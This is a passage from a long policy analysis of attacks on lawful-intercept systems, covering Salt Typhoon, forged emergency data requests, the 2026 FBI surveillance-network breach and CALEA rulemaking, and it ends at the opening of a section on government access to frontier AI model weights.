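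Later press accounts often treat the question as settled. Nextgov/FCW wrote in February 2026 that the group targeted top officials' communications "by accessing" the lawful intercept systems, but gave this as background without attributing it to an official or a document. The statement may be correct, but it adds no evidence for the possibility that Bloomberg's source raised.

The claim that the mandate supplied a ready tool for interception is therefore plausible but unproven. Public evidence shows that the intruders reached wiretap systems, copied court-ordered information and intercepted some people's calls and texts, but not that they used the wiretap systems to intercept them. A reconciliation audit at the affected carriers might have found unauthorised taps that were still running, but the FBI and CISA did not say in November whether anyone had done one. Investigators would have needed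 old logs to find taps that the intruders had already ended, and at some carriers those logs did not exist or had been erased.

### China's denial and the doubt over eviction

China has consistently denied responsibility. On 14 November 2024, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China had no interest in interfering in other countries' affairs through cyberspace. In December, the embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu told the United States to stop its own cyberattacks and not to use cyber security to "smear and slander China" (Fortune, 2024). He repeated the charge of slander in January 2026 (Singh, 2026, *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign*).

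In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a Chinese company that it accused of direct involvement. The advisory, signed by agencies from thirteen countries, names that company and two others as suppliers to China's intelligence services. The agencies would be unlikely to sign it without having seen some supporting intelligence. But the advisory mostly lists technical signs of an intrusion for network defenders to look for, and outside readers cannot use those to check who was behind it.

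As of February 2026, nobody had shown publicly that the intruders were gone. At the December 2024 briefing, CISA's Jeff Greene said, "we cannot say with certainty that the adversary has been evicted", because investigators still did not know the full scope of the breach. Some carriers then announced that they had removed the group, but in June 2025 Route Fifty's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (2025) reported a widespread belief that it was still there. Senator Josh Hawley said the same at a hearing, citing what officials had told senators in private.

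According to the advisory, the intruders keep several ways into a network and sometimes break into administrators' accounts or mail servers to learn whether anyone has noticed them. A carrier that closes one route before finding the others alerts the intruders. If logs are missing, the carrier may be unable to show that it has found every route.

In August 2026, a congressional investigation raised another possible source of exposure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reported that three Chinese state-owned firms had kept equipment, data-centre space or network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This does not show that the firm helped the intruders, since internet traffic often crosses the networks of companies with no ties to the sender.

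Reports in 2026 named more victims of the campaign, with less evidence. In January, *The Telegraph* reported that the group had targeted the phone calls of senior British officials in Downing Street. Nextgov/FCW repeated this in one sentence, without explaining how the intruders had done it or whether they had heard any calls. The advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre signed in 2025 lists the United Kingdom among the places where investigators had observed the activity. This is official evidence of intrusions in Britain, but not of eavesdropping on Downing Street or any misuse of British interception systems.

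The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that the group had breached email systems used by staff of several US House committees, though one of its sources said it was unclear whether the intruders had read the emails. In March, the FBI disclosed suspicious activity on its own networks. A source told CNN that the activity involved a system for managing wiretaps, but any link to Salt Typhoon was unclear (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*).

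## Attacks on the agencies that request the data, 2021–2026

The intruders in the Athens and US cases attacked the carriers. Intruders can also exploit mandated access through the agencies that request the data, without breaking into a carrier. A carrier that patches its routers, checks every order and audits every tap can still deliver intercepted communications to an agency with an intruder in its network, or hand data to a criminal who has taken over a police officer's email account.

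In November 2021, attackers got into a system that the FBI used to send notices from its portal for police agencies, according to TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised*. They sent more than 100,000 emails from real FBI addresses, warning of a fake cyberattack. The emails did not ask for data, but recipients could not have detected the hoax by checking the sender's address.

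### Forged emergency requests

Police looking for a kidnapped child may not have time to find a judge. US law therefore allows a telephone or internet company to give a government agency a customer's data without a court order, if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the agency needs the data immediately. The company may refuse. The agency sends the company an emergency data request, and an employee there decides whether to believe it.

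Criminals have learned to send emergency data requests themselves. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies dated 4 November, says the procedure bypasses additional reviews of whether a request is legitimate. Skipping these reviews makes the procedure fast but also easy to abuse. A request from a compromised government account looks like one from the officer who owns it, and the claim that someone may die discourages the company's employee from taking time to check.

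The notice mentions that Lapsus$, a hacking group, used the technique before 2024. Press reports in March 2022 said that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in mid-2021. The FBI issued its warning because by August 2024 it had seen more posts about the technique on criminal forums. One seller claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Another offered US government credentials and stolen subpoenas, and a third charged $100 for lessons.

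Most of this evidence consists of advertisements, and people selling stolen accounts have reason to exaggerate. The FBI wrote that criminals were "likely" getting into government accounts, but it gave no count of the forged requests or of the companies that complied. The only company it named, PayPal, refused a false request made under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the formal channel through which one country asks another for evidence. The request cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI's notice shows that a market exists, but not how often buyers get what they paid for.

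The FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the laws cited are ones the supposed sender would use. A foreign police force would not normally attach an American subpoena, for example. If doubts remain, the FBI advised contacting both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. Contacting the authority matters more, because a reply to a compromised account goes to the intruder. The FBI also recommended that companies get to know their local FBI field office in advance, which would give them a contact whose details did not come from the request.

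These checks will catch a careless forger, but only the call to the agency will stop one who has a real account and a correctly worded document. That call takes time, and in a real emergency someone could die because of the delay, so a company cannot simply treat every request as suspect until someone proves otherwise.

A reconciliation audit doesn't help either, because a forged request that an employee has accepted appears on both lists. A company could check an ordinary order with the court, or verify the judge's signature if courts adopted the electronic warrants that David Farber proposed in 1994. No judge signs an emergency request, so neither check is possible. Agencies could sign their own requests, but this would protect companies only if an intruder who took over an officer's account could not also use the officer's signing key.

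Much of the FBI's remaining advice was about account security. It recommended passwords of at least 16 characters, phishing-resistant two-factor authentication, and administrator accounts that are enabled only when needed. Companies that receive data requests gain little protection from forged ones by adopting these measures, because the accounts at risk belong to police forces around the world. The notice also told organisations to review their suppliers and monitor every connection to them. Fifteen months later, the FBI was investigating an intrusion into its own network through a third party.

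### The breach of an FBI surveillance network

On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries from a system on its network, and it later informed Congress in a notice that reporters obtained in early March. According to Associated Press' *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* (2026), the FBI described the system in the notice as unclassified and said it held two kinds of sensitive material: returns from legal process (the data that companies send back in answer to orders), including pen register and trap-and-trace data, and personal information about the subjects of FBI investigations.

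The notice said the intruder had used sophisticated techniques to exploit the FBI's network security controls, by way of "a commercial internet service provider vendor's infrastructure". This could mean an internet provider that supplied the FBI, or a company that supplied an internet provider. An FBI spokesperson later told reporters that the intruder had gained access "through a third party", which fits either reading (Nextgov/FCW, *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*). Neither statement explained what the intruder did after reaching the FBI's network, or how long they had been there before unusual activity appeared in the logs.

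The published wording of the notice describes the data the system held but doesn't specify what the intruder took. Two unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW that the FBI had found that the breach exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers. They were describing a Justice Department notice to Congress, so the information probably comes from an official document, but the FBI did not repeat it on the record. No published account says how many numbers were involved.

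It is also unclear whether the intruder reached anything besides stored returns. A source told Reid and colleagues that the incident was "related to" a system for managing wiretaps and foreign-intelligence warrants. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) also describes the networks as ones the bureau uses to manage wiretaps. Access to pending orders would have let the intruder warn targets before a tap began, whereas the returns would have revealed only surveillance that was already running or had ended. The quoted parts of the notice mention returns and personal data but no pending orders. An unclassified system also should not have held applications for foreign-intelligence warrants, because the government normally classifies them.

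### The "major incident" classification

On 23 March, senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident", according to Politico reporting cited in TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The term comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which governs how US agencies protect their computers. It applies when an incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, foreign relations or the economy. A breach that puts personal information at serious risk can also qualify, as Thomas (2026) explains in *FBI Warns Congress*.

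An agency must notify Congress within seven days of making this determination. The seven days start when the agency makes the determination rather than when it discovers the incident, which is why the FBI could make its determination 34 days after noticing the abnormal logs. It had already reported the suspicious activity to Congress by 4 March.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, told Politico that only a few agencies declare a major incident each year. She knew of no such declaration about the FBI's own networks since at least 2020, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* (2026).

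Either a risk to national security or a compromise of personal data is enough for the classification, and the FBI did not say which one applied. The classification is good evidence that officials expected serious harm, but much weaker evidence of what the intruder copied. Some of the coverage read more into it than it can support. Politico took it to suggest that the hackers had compromised "swathes of sensitive data". IBTimes UK went further and suggested that the FBI had found both a national security risk and a compromise of personal data.

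### Suspicions about China

Neither the FBI's public statements nor the March notice named a culprit. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a suspected Chinese connection, and other outlets repeated it, citing unnamed officials and congressional aides. Nextgov/FCW wrote that it had not independently confirmed a definitive link.

Politicians' comments made the suspicion of China sound more official than it was. On 2 April the House Select Committee on China described the breach as a "China-linked cyber intrusion" into the FBI's "Virgin Islands systems", in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *FBI Warns Congress of 'Major' Cyber Hack Involving China* (2026). The post offered no evidence of its own. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, also spoke as though China were responsible. He may have known more than the public, because his committee was in touch with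 CISA about the incident.

Fox News reported the Virgin Islands location. If that is correct, it would matter, because a system that served only a small regional office would hold data on far fewer targets than a national one. But an intruder can also enter a national system through a regional office, and the FBI has not commented on either possibility.

The system's name is also uncertain. IBTimes UK reports that specialist websites identified it as DCS-3000, also called Red Hook, but that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed this. FBI documents released in 2007 describe DCS-3000 as the bureau's tool for collecting pen register and trap-and-trace data, so the name fits, but the websites may simply have inferred it by matching the notice to those documents.

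Several outlets suggested that Salt Typhoon was responsible. That group also used trusted connections between networks and wanted surveillance data, but other intruders use such connections too, and the public knows the FBI intruder's methods only from a few phrases in the notice. Officials had also said that the carriers might never have fully removed Salt Typhoon, which would have left the group well placed to attack a carrier's customers. That possibility makes the theory plausible, but it is not evidence that the group carried out such an attack.

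The FBI had apparently published no findings by late November 2026. An Associated Press report that month, Tucker's *Source*, described the case only as an investigation into "suspicious activities" that the bureau had disclosed in March.

### What the numbers reveal

A foreign intelligence service can learn from pen register data without hearing any calls. It can check whether its own officers' numbers are among the targets, as it could with the list that intruders reportedly reached at Google. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that a service could use the data to decide whom to "cut ties with, or bring back".

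The returns also show which of an officer's contacts the FBI can see. If he has telephoned a source in a US company, the source's number appears in his returns, so the FBI has it. If the FBI has also obtained a pen register on the source, his service can assume that investigators noticed the calls and followed them up. If the source appears only as a contact, there may still be time to warn him. A list of targets alone would show only whether the source was already under surveillance.

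Pen register data also exposes investigations early, because pen registers are easier to get than wiretaps and investigators tend to use them first, to find out whom a suspect talks to. An intruder who reads this data may therefore see more targets than one who reads wiretap orders, including people whom the FBI has only begun to suspect.

According to the notice, the system also held personal information about the subjects of investigations. If the intruder copied this along with the phone numbers, he would not have had to work out who most of the numbers belonged to. But the FBI may keep its most important counterintelligence cases on classified networks. If it does, the breached system would have been more useful for learning about criminal investigations than for finding out which Chinese spies the FBI had discovered.

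### Why the system was unclassified

The US government classifies information according to the damage its disclosure would do to national security, so a pen register return in a drug case would rarely qualify. Local police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and telephone company employees may have to handle the return, and most of them have no security clearance. Judges can seal the orders, and agencies mark the data "law enforcement sensitive". These measures restrict who may read a record but do not require the agency to keep it on a classified network.

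Thousands of such records together reveal much more to an intruder than a single return, because they show whom the FBI is watching and not just whom one suspect called. US classification rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that would damage national security. The FBI nonetheless kept this collection on an unclassified system, which an intruder could reach through a commercial company's infrastructure. Agencies keep classified networks separate from the public internet, which would have made this route much harder.

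There were practical reasons to keep the system unclassified, since agents who need call records every day and have to share them with local detectives would work more slowly on a classified network. But that choice is hard to reconcile with the government's later assessment. If officials declared a major incident because they expected harm to national security, they had concluded that data they did not consider worth classifying could cause such harm.

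The breach also strengthens Sean Vitka's argument that the FBI could not protect a key to everyone's phones. Salt Typhoon gave that argument little support because the intruders breached carriers, but the network breached in 2026 was the FBI's own. The FBI would presumably guard such a key more closely than a store of call records. Still, it had reason to expect that outsiders would target the call records, since Chinese intruders had copied similar information from carriers less than two years earlier.

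Companies cannot control how well an agency protects the data it receives. Current and former officials told Reid and colleagues that the FBI's ability to respond to cyberattacks had declined after its director, Kash Patel, pushed out senior technology officials and experts who had overseen the response to Salt Typhoon. Nobody has shown that these departures contributed to the breach. But a carrier can neither prevent such changes nor withhold data because of them, since a valid order obliges it to deliver the data.

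### Staff files, crime records and court files

In September 2026, the criminal group ShinyHunters said it had stolen data on thousands of current and former FBI employees. The FBI acknowledged the group's claim to have compromised its recruitment site, FBIJobs.gov, and said it was investigating. Reuters' *Hacked FBI data has sensitive information about employees’ intelligence roles* examines a 5,000-line sample, which lists names, home addresses, social security numbers, emergency contacts and, for some people, assignments.

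The sample placed 18 people in work such as "telecom intercept", covert access or electronic surveillance, and 14 in units concerned with China. Reuters confirmed the personal details of more than 22 people and matched the careers or titles of eight, but could not verify the whole file. If the assignments are accurate, an intelligence service could use the list to choose whom to recruit, impersonate or target with malicious emails. An attacker seeking interception data would want access to these people's accounts. The police later made several arrests in the case, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026).

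On 20 November, CNN and NBC reported that hackers had breached the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police across the country use to look up fugitives, missing persons and stolen property. Like the surveillance system, it is restricted but unclassified. The FBI declined to comment at first, and four days later Patel refused to give details, citing an active investigation (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*). Within days, the Treasury disclosed a breach at its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects the reports that banks must file on suspicious transactions (Cybernews, *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*). No public evidence connects either incident to the February breach.

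The crime database is not an interception system, but reports about it raised the danger of altered records, which coverage of the surveillance network had mostly passed over. A former FBI official quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump downplays FBI data breach of NCIC, adds 'positive spin'* (2026) worried more about altered records than stolen ones, because officers rely on them to decide whether someone is wanted or dangerous. An intruder who could change pen register returns could similarly delete a contact before an analyst saw it. Comparing the returns with the carrier's records, as Sherr and colleagues recommended in 2005, would expose the deletion if the carrier had kept an unaltered copy.

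IBTimes UK reported that hackers with suspected links to Russia breached the federal courts' case management system in mid-2025 and tried to alter records in cases involving Russian suspects, though it gave no source for the attempted changes. An intruder who could write to a court's files could make a forged order look genuine even to a carrier that checked with the court.

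## How governments responded to Salt Typhoon, 2024–2026

After the breach of the carriers' wiretap systems, US agencies first issued non-binding advice to carriers. The FCC then tried to make much of it legally binding, but gave up ten months later. Meanwhile, governments in Britain, Canada and the EU sought more access to communications, including encrypted ones.

### Advice on hardening and encryption

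In early December 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* with their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They advised carriers to patch their routers, turn off Cisco's Smart Install feature, manage equipment over a physically separate network and send logs to a central store. These measures addressed weaknesses the intruders are known to exploit.

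The agencies also advised carriers to store the correct settings for every router centrally, and never to treat a router's own copy as the authoritative record. Carriers can then compare the two copies to find changes that nobody approved, such as an instruction to mirror a customer's traffic. The comparison works like a reconciliation audit and has the same weakness, because an intruder who can alter a router's software may also control the settings it reports.

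Officials also advised the public to use encryption. "Encryption is your friend," CISA's Jeff Greene told reporters on 3 December, and two weeks later CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, such as Signal. The FBI official at the briefing was more guarded, recommending "responsibly managed encryption", the bureau's term for encryption that still lets a company produce readable data under a warrant. According to EPIC (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, the FBI took the "unprecedented step" of recommending end-to-end encryption to Americans, but the bureau had not given up its view that providers should be able to undo encryption.

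### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry

The Cyber Safety Review Board was supposed to find out how the intruders had succeeded. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had set up this panel of officials and private-sector experts in 2022 to study major cyber incidents. In an April 2024 report, the board blamed an earlier Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. It opened its inquiry into Salt Typhoon that December.

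On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The department said it wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources. The board had published nothing on Salt Typhoon.

The board could not compel companies to give evidence, so it might never have learned whether the intruders started wiretaps of their own. But it had publicly identified Microsoft's specific mistakes in an earlier report, and it was the closest US equivalent to the aviation-style oversight that Prevelakis and Spinellis had recommended after the Athens case.

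### The FCC's reading of CALEA

On 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what existing law means. It concluded that CALEA's security clause, section 105, required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) explains that this duty covered how carriers managed their networks as well as the equipment they used. SecurityWeek reported that it also applied to broadband and internet telephone providers.

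The ruling took effect immediately because it interpreted a law that already bound the carriers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FCC wrote that a carrier would be unlikely to meet its duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication. It also proposed new rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to write and carry out plans to manage cybersecurity and supply-chain risks.

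On 18 February, trade associations for the wireless, cable and broadband industries (CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom) asked the FCC to reconsider its ruling. EPIC opposed the request, and in July it met FCC staff to defend the ruling, joined by the consumer group Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank (EPIC, 2025).

Section 105 requires a carrier to "ensure" that nobody starts an unauthorised tap "within its switching premises", and the legal dispute is about those quoted words. "Ensure" favours the January ruling, because a carrier cannot guarantee there will be no such taps if outsiders can log in to its switches. The carriers' case is helped by "within its switching premises", which limits the duty to one part of the network.

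A reading between the two is probably stronger. At two carriers, the intruders explored other parts of the network before they reached the CALEA system, so a carrier that protects only the wiretap equipment does little to ensure its security. The duty should therefore extend to any system that gives an intruder a way into the switches or the wiretap equipment. The duty is harder to apply to a billing database in another building, although the theft of call records was the largest part of the breach. A ruling limited to the switches and the routes into them would have been easier to defend, but it would have covered less of what the intruders took.

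### Blaze's proposals for the interception function

The FCC had asked carriers to protect their networks but had not changed what CALEA required them to install. On 2 April 2025, Matt Blaze, who had taken part in the Pennsylvania wiretap studies, proposed changing those requirements in written testimony to a House subcommittee. He called court-authorised wiretaps an important tool, but said that requiring a wiretap interface in every switch was "effectively an open invitation to foreign adversaries". At a minimum, he wanted Congress to require rigorous security testing of interception functions and make carriers keep them off by default.

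Blaze wanted testers to repeat their reviews over time and whenever carriers introduced new services or equipment. The repeat reviews would cover upgrades like the one that brought Ericsson's interception software into Vodafone's Greek network. They would also fill the gap in the FCC's oversight that Landau had noticed in 2011.

Testing would help only if someone had to act on the results. Cross had pointed out that a mandate can oblige a carrier to keep a flawed system running, so Congress would need to decide whether a failed test suspends the duty to intercept, and who may suspend it. Without such a rule, the tests would mainly produce a list of known flaws in systems still in use, which would be valuable to intruders.

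Keeping the interception functions off by default would address a different problem, which is that carriers now leave them on even in facilities with no active wiretaps. Suppose a carrier has 1,000 switches and taps running on 50 of them. If it turned the function off on the other 950, an intruder in one of those switches would have to turn it on before starting a tap. The carrier could treat any activation without a wiretap order as an alarm. The benefit would be smaller in a network with a few large, centralised switches, because most of them would nearly always have a tap running.

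Turning off an interception function may achieve little, since the Athens intruders operated interception software that Vodafone was not using. An intruder can turn on software that is installed but disabled, unless doing so requires something he cannot get from inside the switch. A carrier could prevent this by not installing the software until an interception order arrives, or by requiring someone to turn a physical key to enable it. Either would offer more protection than a setting that an administrator can change remotely.

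Some critics of government access thought Blaze had conceded too much. In *Matt Blaze*, a blog post quoting the testimony, Muffett (2025) objected that Blaze left "too much wiggle room" by discussing encrypted services such as Signal together with telephone switches whose surveillance functions are off by default. If lawmakers accept that a dormant wiretap is safe in a telephone switch, they may ask for one in a messaging app.

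Police and prosecutors have a reasonable case for keeping a mandate. A warrant is useless if the carrier cannot execute it, and in a kidnapping police cannot wait for engineers to build a tap. Without CALEA, police would depend on what each carrier chose to provide, or would have to hack suspects' phones. Repealing CALEA also would not have kept the intruders out of the two networks where they entered elsewhere and then reached the wiretap system.

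These arguments are stronger against repeal than against Blaze's minimum changes. He would have kept the carriers' duty to intercept, so the police could still have used wiretaps. The police could object to the delay while a carrier turned the function on, and carriers could object to the cost of testing. Both are real problems, but a carrier could shorten the delay by practising the procedure, and the government could pay for the tests, as it had paid for much of the original software.

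### The FCC withdraws its ruling

On 20 November 2025 the FCC voted two to one to rescind the January ruling and withdraw the proposed rules. Brendan Carr, whom Trump had made chairman, and Olivia Trusty voted for the change, and Anna Gomez dissented.

The FCC majority called the ruling unlawful and ineffective in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). It adopted the narrow reading of the law, under which Congress had required carriers to allow lawful wiretaps in a certain part of their networks. It argued that the previous FCC had turned this requirement into a duty to follow specific management practices throughout their networks. It also argued that the ruling did not match the actual threats and did not suit the "agile and collaborative" approach the majority preferred.

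The majority said cooperation had already worked. Carriers had agreed to patch outdated equipment faster, review who had access to their systems, disable unnecessary outbound connections, search harder for intruders, and share more information with the government and each other. The FCC called this a significant change since January. Its evidence for the commitments was a letter that CTIA's lawyers had filed on 16 October. The letter is good evidence of what the carriers promised, but not of how much they had done or whether that work would have stopped Salt Typhoon.

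The carriers' main argument for voluntary measures is that attackers change their methods faster than regulators can change rules. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the three trade associations said companies needed "agility" to deal with complex threats and that the ruling had hindered them. This argument has some force, because a company that has to prove it followed last year's checklist may spend money on paperwork that it could have spent looking for intruders.

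But the argument fits this breach poorly. In the same order, the FCC acknowledged that the intruders had used publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses". Carriers did not need unusual agility to install patches that had been available for years, and a rule requiring them to do so would not have quickly become outdated.

Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, argued for a duty because, without an enforceable standard, nobody could determine after the next breach which safeguards a carrier should have had. She pointed out that the majority had listed cybersecurity requirements that carriers already faced under securities and state law, and had itself imposed some on operators of undersea cables. The majority evidently accepted that requirements were sometimes necessary. She also said her colleagues had declined her proposal for a bipartisan rulemaking, with public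 comment, to improve the January measures.

Gomez was less convincing on the statute. She quoted section 105 and concluded that it placed an "affirmative cybersecurity obligation" on carriers, but did not explain how far the phrase "within its switching premises" limited that obligation. Her proposed rulemaking might have settled that question.

The FCC had never published either document in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette (FCC, 2025). The comment period on a proposed rule normally starts with that publication, so the proposed risk-management rules seem never to have reached formal comment. After the vote, section 105 and the FCC's older rules on carriers' employees still applied, as they had throughout the Salt Typhoon intrusions.

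### The study that CISA withheld

A week before the vote, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner had asked for mandatory minimum cybersecurity standards for carriers, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Slam CISA for Hiding ‘Shocking’ Telecom Security Report*. They also demanded the release of an unclassified study that CISA had commissioned from independent experts in 2022. The public did not see it until November 2026, more than four years after it was completed.

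The study concerns the signalling messages that telephone companies exchange. When a subscriber travels abroad, the foreign carrier has to ask the home carrier who the subscriber is and where to send calls. Older networks send these messages through a protocol called Signaling System 7 (SS7), whose designers assumed that everyone connected to it could be trusted. Someone with access to the system can therefore send a false message and have another carrier act on it. In its complaint against CISA, EPIC (2025) says that attackers can locate a phone, intercept texts, and redirect or listen to calls. Upgrading a network may not solve the problem, because phones often fall back on older protocols to make calls or send texts.

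The experts found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks and called the situation "perilous and untenable", according to *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, a Reuters article published by CNA. They warned that connections with foreign carriers could give attackers "trusted" access, and that few people yet understood how easily someone could compromise US networks from anywhere in the world. According to EPIC, they also examined Diameter, a newer signalling protocol, and recommended ways to secure the networks.

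Wyden's staff could read the study only at CISA's office. He asked CISA's director, Jen Easterly, to release it, and in February 2024 he wrote to President Biden about the threat. Wyden (2025) told the Senate that neither acted. He also described a whistleblower report by CISA's top telecoms security expert, who had told the FCC of "numerous incidents" in which outsiders had accessed the location data of US phone users. The expert wrote that foreign surveillance also included monitoring calls and texts and delivering spyware to phones.

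EPIC requested the study under the Freedom of Information Act in 2024. That November, DHS withheld all 111 pages, as EPIC (2024) recounts in its appeal. The department invoked a privilege for internal deliberations, arguing that disclosure would discourage people from giving their views. This is a weak reason to withhold an entire technical study by outside experts, although the case for withholding details that could help an attacker was stronger. EPIC sued in June 2025.

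In July 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to force publication of the study, and CISA then said it intended to release it (Wyden and Warner). The House had still not voted by mid-November. A CISA spokeswoman told Nextgov/FCW that the study was "based on vulnerabilities dating back to the mid-1990s" (*Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report*, 2025). The study is still important, because attackers can exploit old flaws that carriers have not fixed.

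EPIC published a redacted copy, which it had obtained through the lawsuit, on 19 November 2026 (EPIC). The copy is titled *U.S. Telecommunications Security 2022*, although the senators had called the document *U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022*. Bloomberg and Reuters reported on it the same day.

Wyden had already said in 2025 that if CISA had published the study in 2022, Congress would have had "ample time" to require cybersecurity standards "in time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks". For that to be true, Congress would have had to quickly pass a law covering the weaknesses that the intruders used, and carriers would have had to comply before the intruders arrived.

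The second condition is doubtful if the law had focused on SS7. Gallagher quotes a former US official familiar with the breaches, who said the intruders used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to enter the networks. A second former official agreed that they had not entered through SS7. Both spoke anonymously, but their account fits the 2025 advisory. Fixing SS7 would still have left unpatched equipment and weak passwords for intruders to exploit. A broader law might have addressed some of these weaknesses.

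The dates also weaken Wyden's argument. The FBI and the 2025 advisory both date the start of the campaign to 2021 or earlier. A law passed after June 2022 could not have prevented intrusions that had already happened, though it might have limited what the intruders took or helped carriers find them.

Publishing the study might not have moved Congress to act, either. CISA shared it with members of Congress and their staff, so some lawmakers knew of the danger, although they could not debate it openly. Salt Typhoon gave them a far stronger reason to act than a technical study could have, yet Wyden and Warner were still asking for mandatory standards a year after the breach became public. Publication would have let outside experts press carriers to fix SS7, which would have been worthwhile in itself, but the evidence does not support the claim that it would have prevented Salt Typhoon.

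The study is also relevant to the dispute over CALEA. Foreign carriers need signalling access so that phones work abroad, and no wiretap law created that access. If outsiders can use it to redirect calls, repealing CALEA would not stop foreign governments from listening to Americans.

### Demands for access in Britain, Canada and the EU

While US officials were recommending encryption, the British government was seeking access to encrypted data. In January 2025 it reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to hand over data. The *Washington Post* reported that the notice covered users' encrypted iCloud backups worldwide. In February Apple stopped offering British users Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts backups with keys Apple does not hold. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In August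 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which authorizes these notices, does not forbid the government to create a systemic weakness, meaning one that exposes users other than the target. The minister must consider the public interest in secure telecommunications, as well as the demand's technical feasibility and cost. A judicial commissioner then decides whether to approve the notice as necessary and proportionate. If the company asks for a review, a technical advisory board examines the technical requirements and the costs. The act does not require anyone to test the finished system by trying to break into it. Because the company generally may not disclose the notice, independent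 researchers may not know that there is something to test.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-2 in June 2025. The bill would let the government require electronic service providers to build and maintain the means to give authorities access to data. As a safeguard, a provider would not have to comply if doing so would introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into the protections on its service or prevent the provider from fixing one. In October the government moved many of the bill's border measures into a separate bill, C-12, which did not include the access provisions.

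The value of that safeguard depends on the definition of "systemic", which Bill C-2 left to later regulations. Under the British ghost proposal of 2018, for example, every copy of a messaging app could secretly add the police to a conversation. A government could argue that this weakness is not systemic because the police use it only against named suspects, while an engineer would answer that the feature is present on everyone's phone. Under Bill C-2, the provider would have to raise that objection itself, and the government that wanted the access would have written the definition.

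The EU's plans are at an earlier stage. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on law enforcement access to data, covering the retention of communications records, cross-border interception and encrypted data. It planned a separate technology roadmap in 2026 to identify and assess possible ways to give law enforcement access to encrypted data. The Commission said these should protect cybersecurity and fundamental rights. But the 2025 roadmap is not a law, so it contains no binding safeguard against systemic weakness and no procedure for testing one.

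Any eventual EU law would be constrained by the European Convention on Human Rights, a non-EU treaty that binds all EU member states. In February 2024, in *Podchasov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian order requiring the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages. The court accepted that Telegram could comply only by weakening encryption for all its users, and ruled that such a requirement was disproportionate. EU governments would therefore have to show that a new method of access did not weaken encryption for everyone, and a court would need technical evidence about how the method worked and whom it exposed.

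## Government access to facilities that hold frontier AI models, as of late 2026

No known law in force requires an AI developer to maintain a permanent means for a government to access its model weights. Laws in the EU and Britain come closest. The European Commission can order a developer to give it access to weights for an evaluation, but it has to adopt a decision each time. Britain can order a telecommunications operator to maintain a permanent means of carrying out warrants, and the law may define such operators broadly enough to include an AI company. No such order to an AI company is public, though the law generally bars recipients from disclosing one. The other measures are audits, voluntary pledges and proposals to track AI chips.

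### Why governments want access

Wiretap laws mainly help governments collect evidence or intelligence about particular people. Governments have broader reasons to look inside AI facilities, only some of which require access to the weights.

Governments want to know what malicious people could do with a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block them, so an evaluator who tests the public version learns mostly how well those safeguards work. A thief with the weights could remove the safeguards, so the evaluator also needs to test a version without them. The developer can offer that version through an API, which lets outside programs query the model while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Evaluators with access to the weights can also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, examine its internal calculations and check that it is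 the model the company sells.

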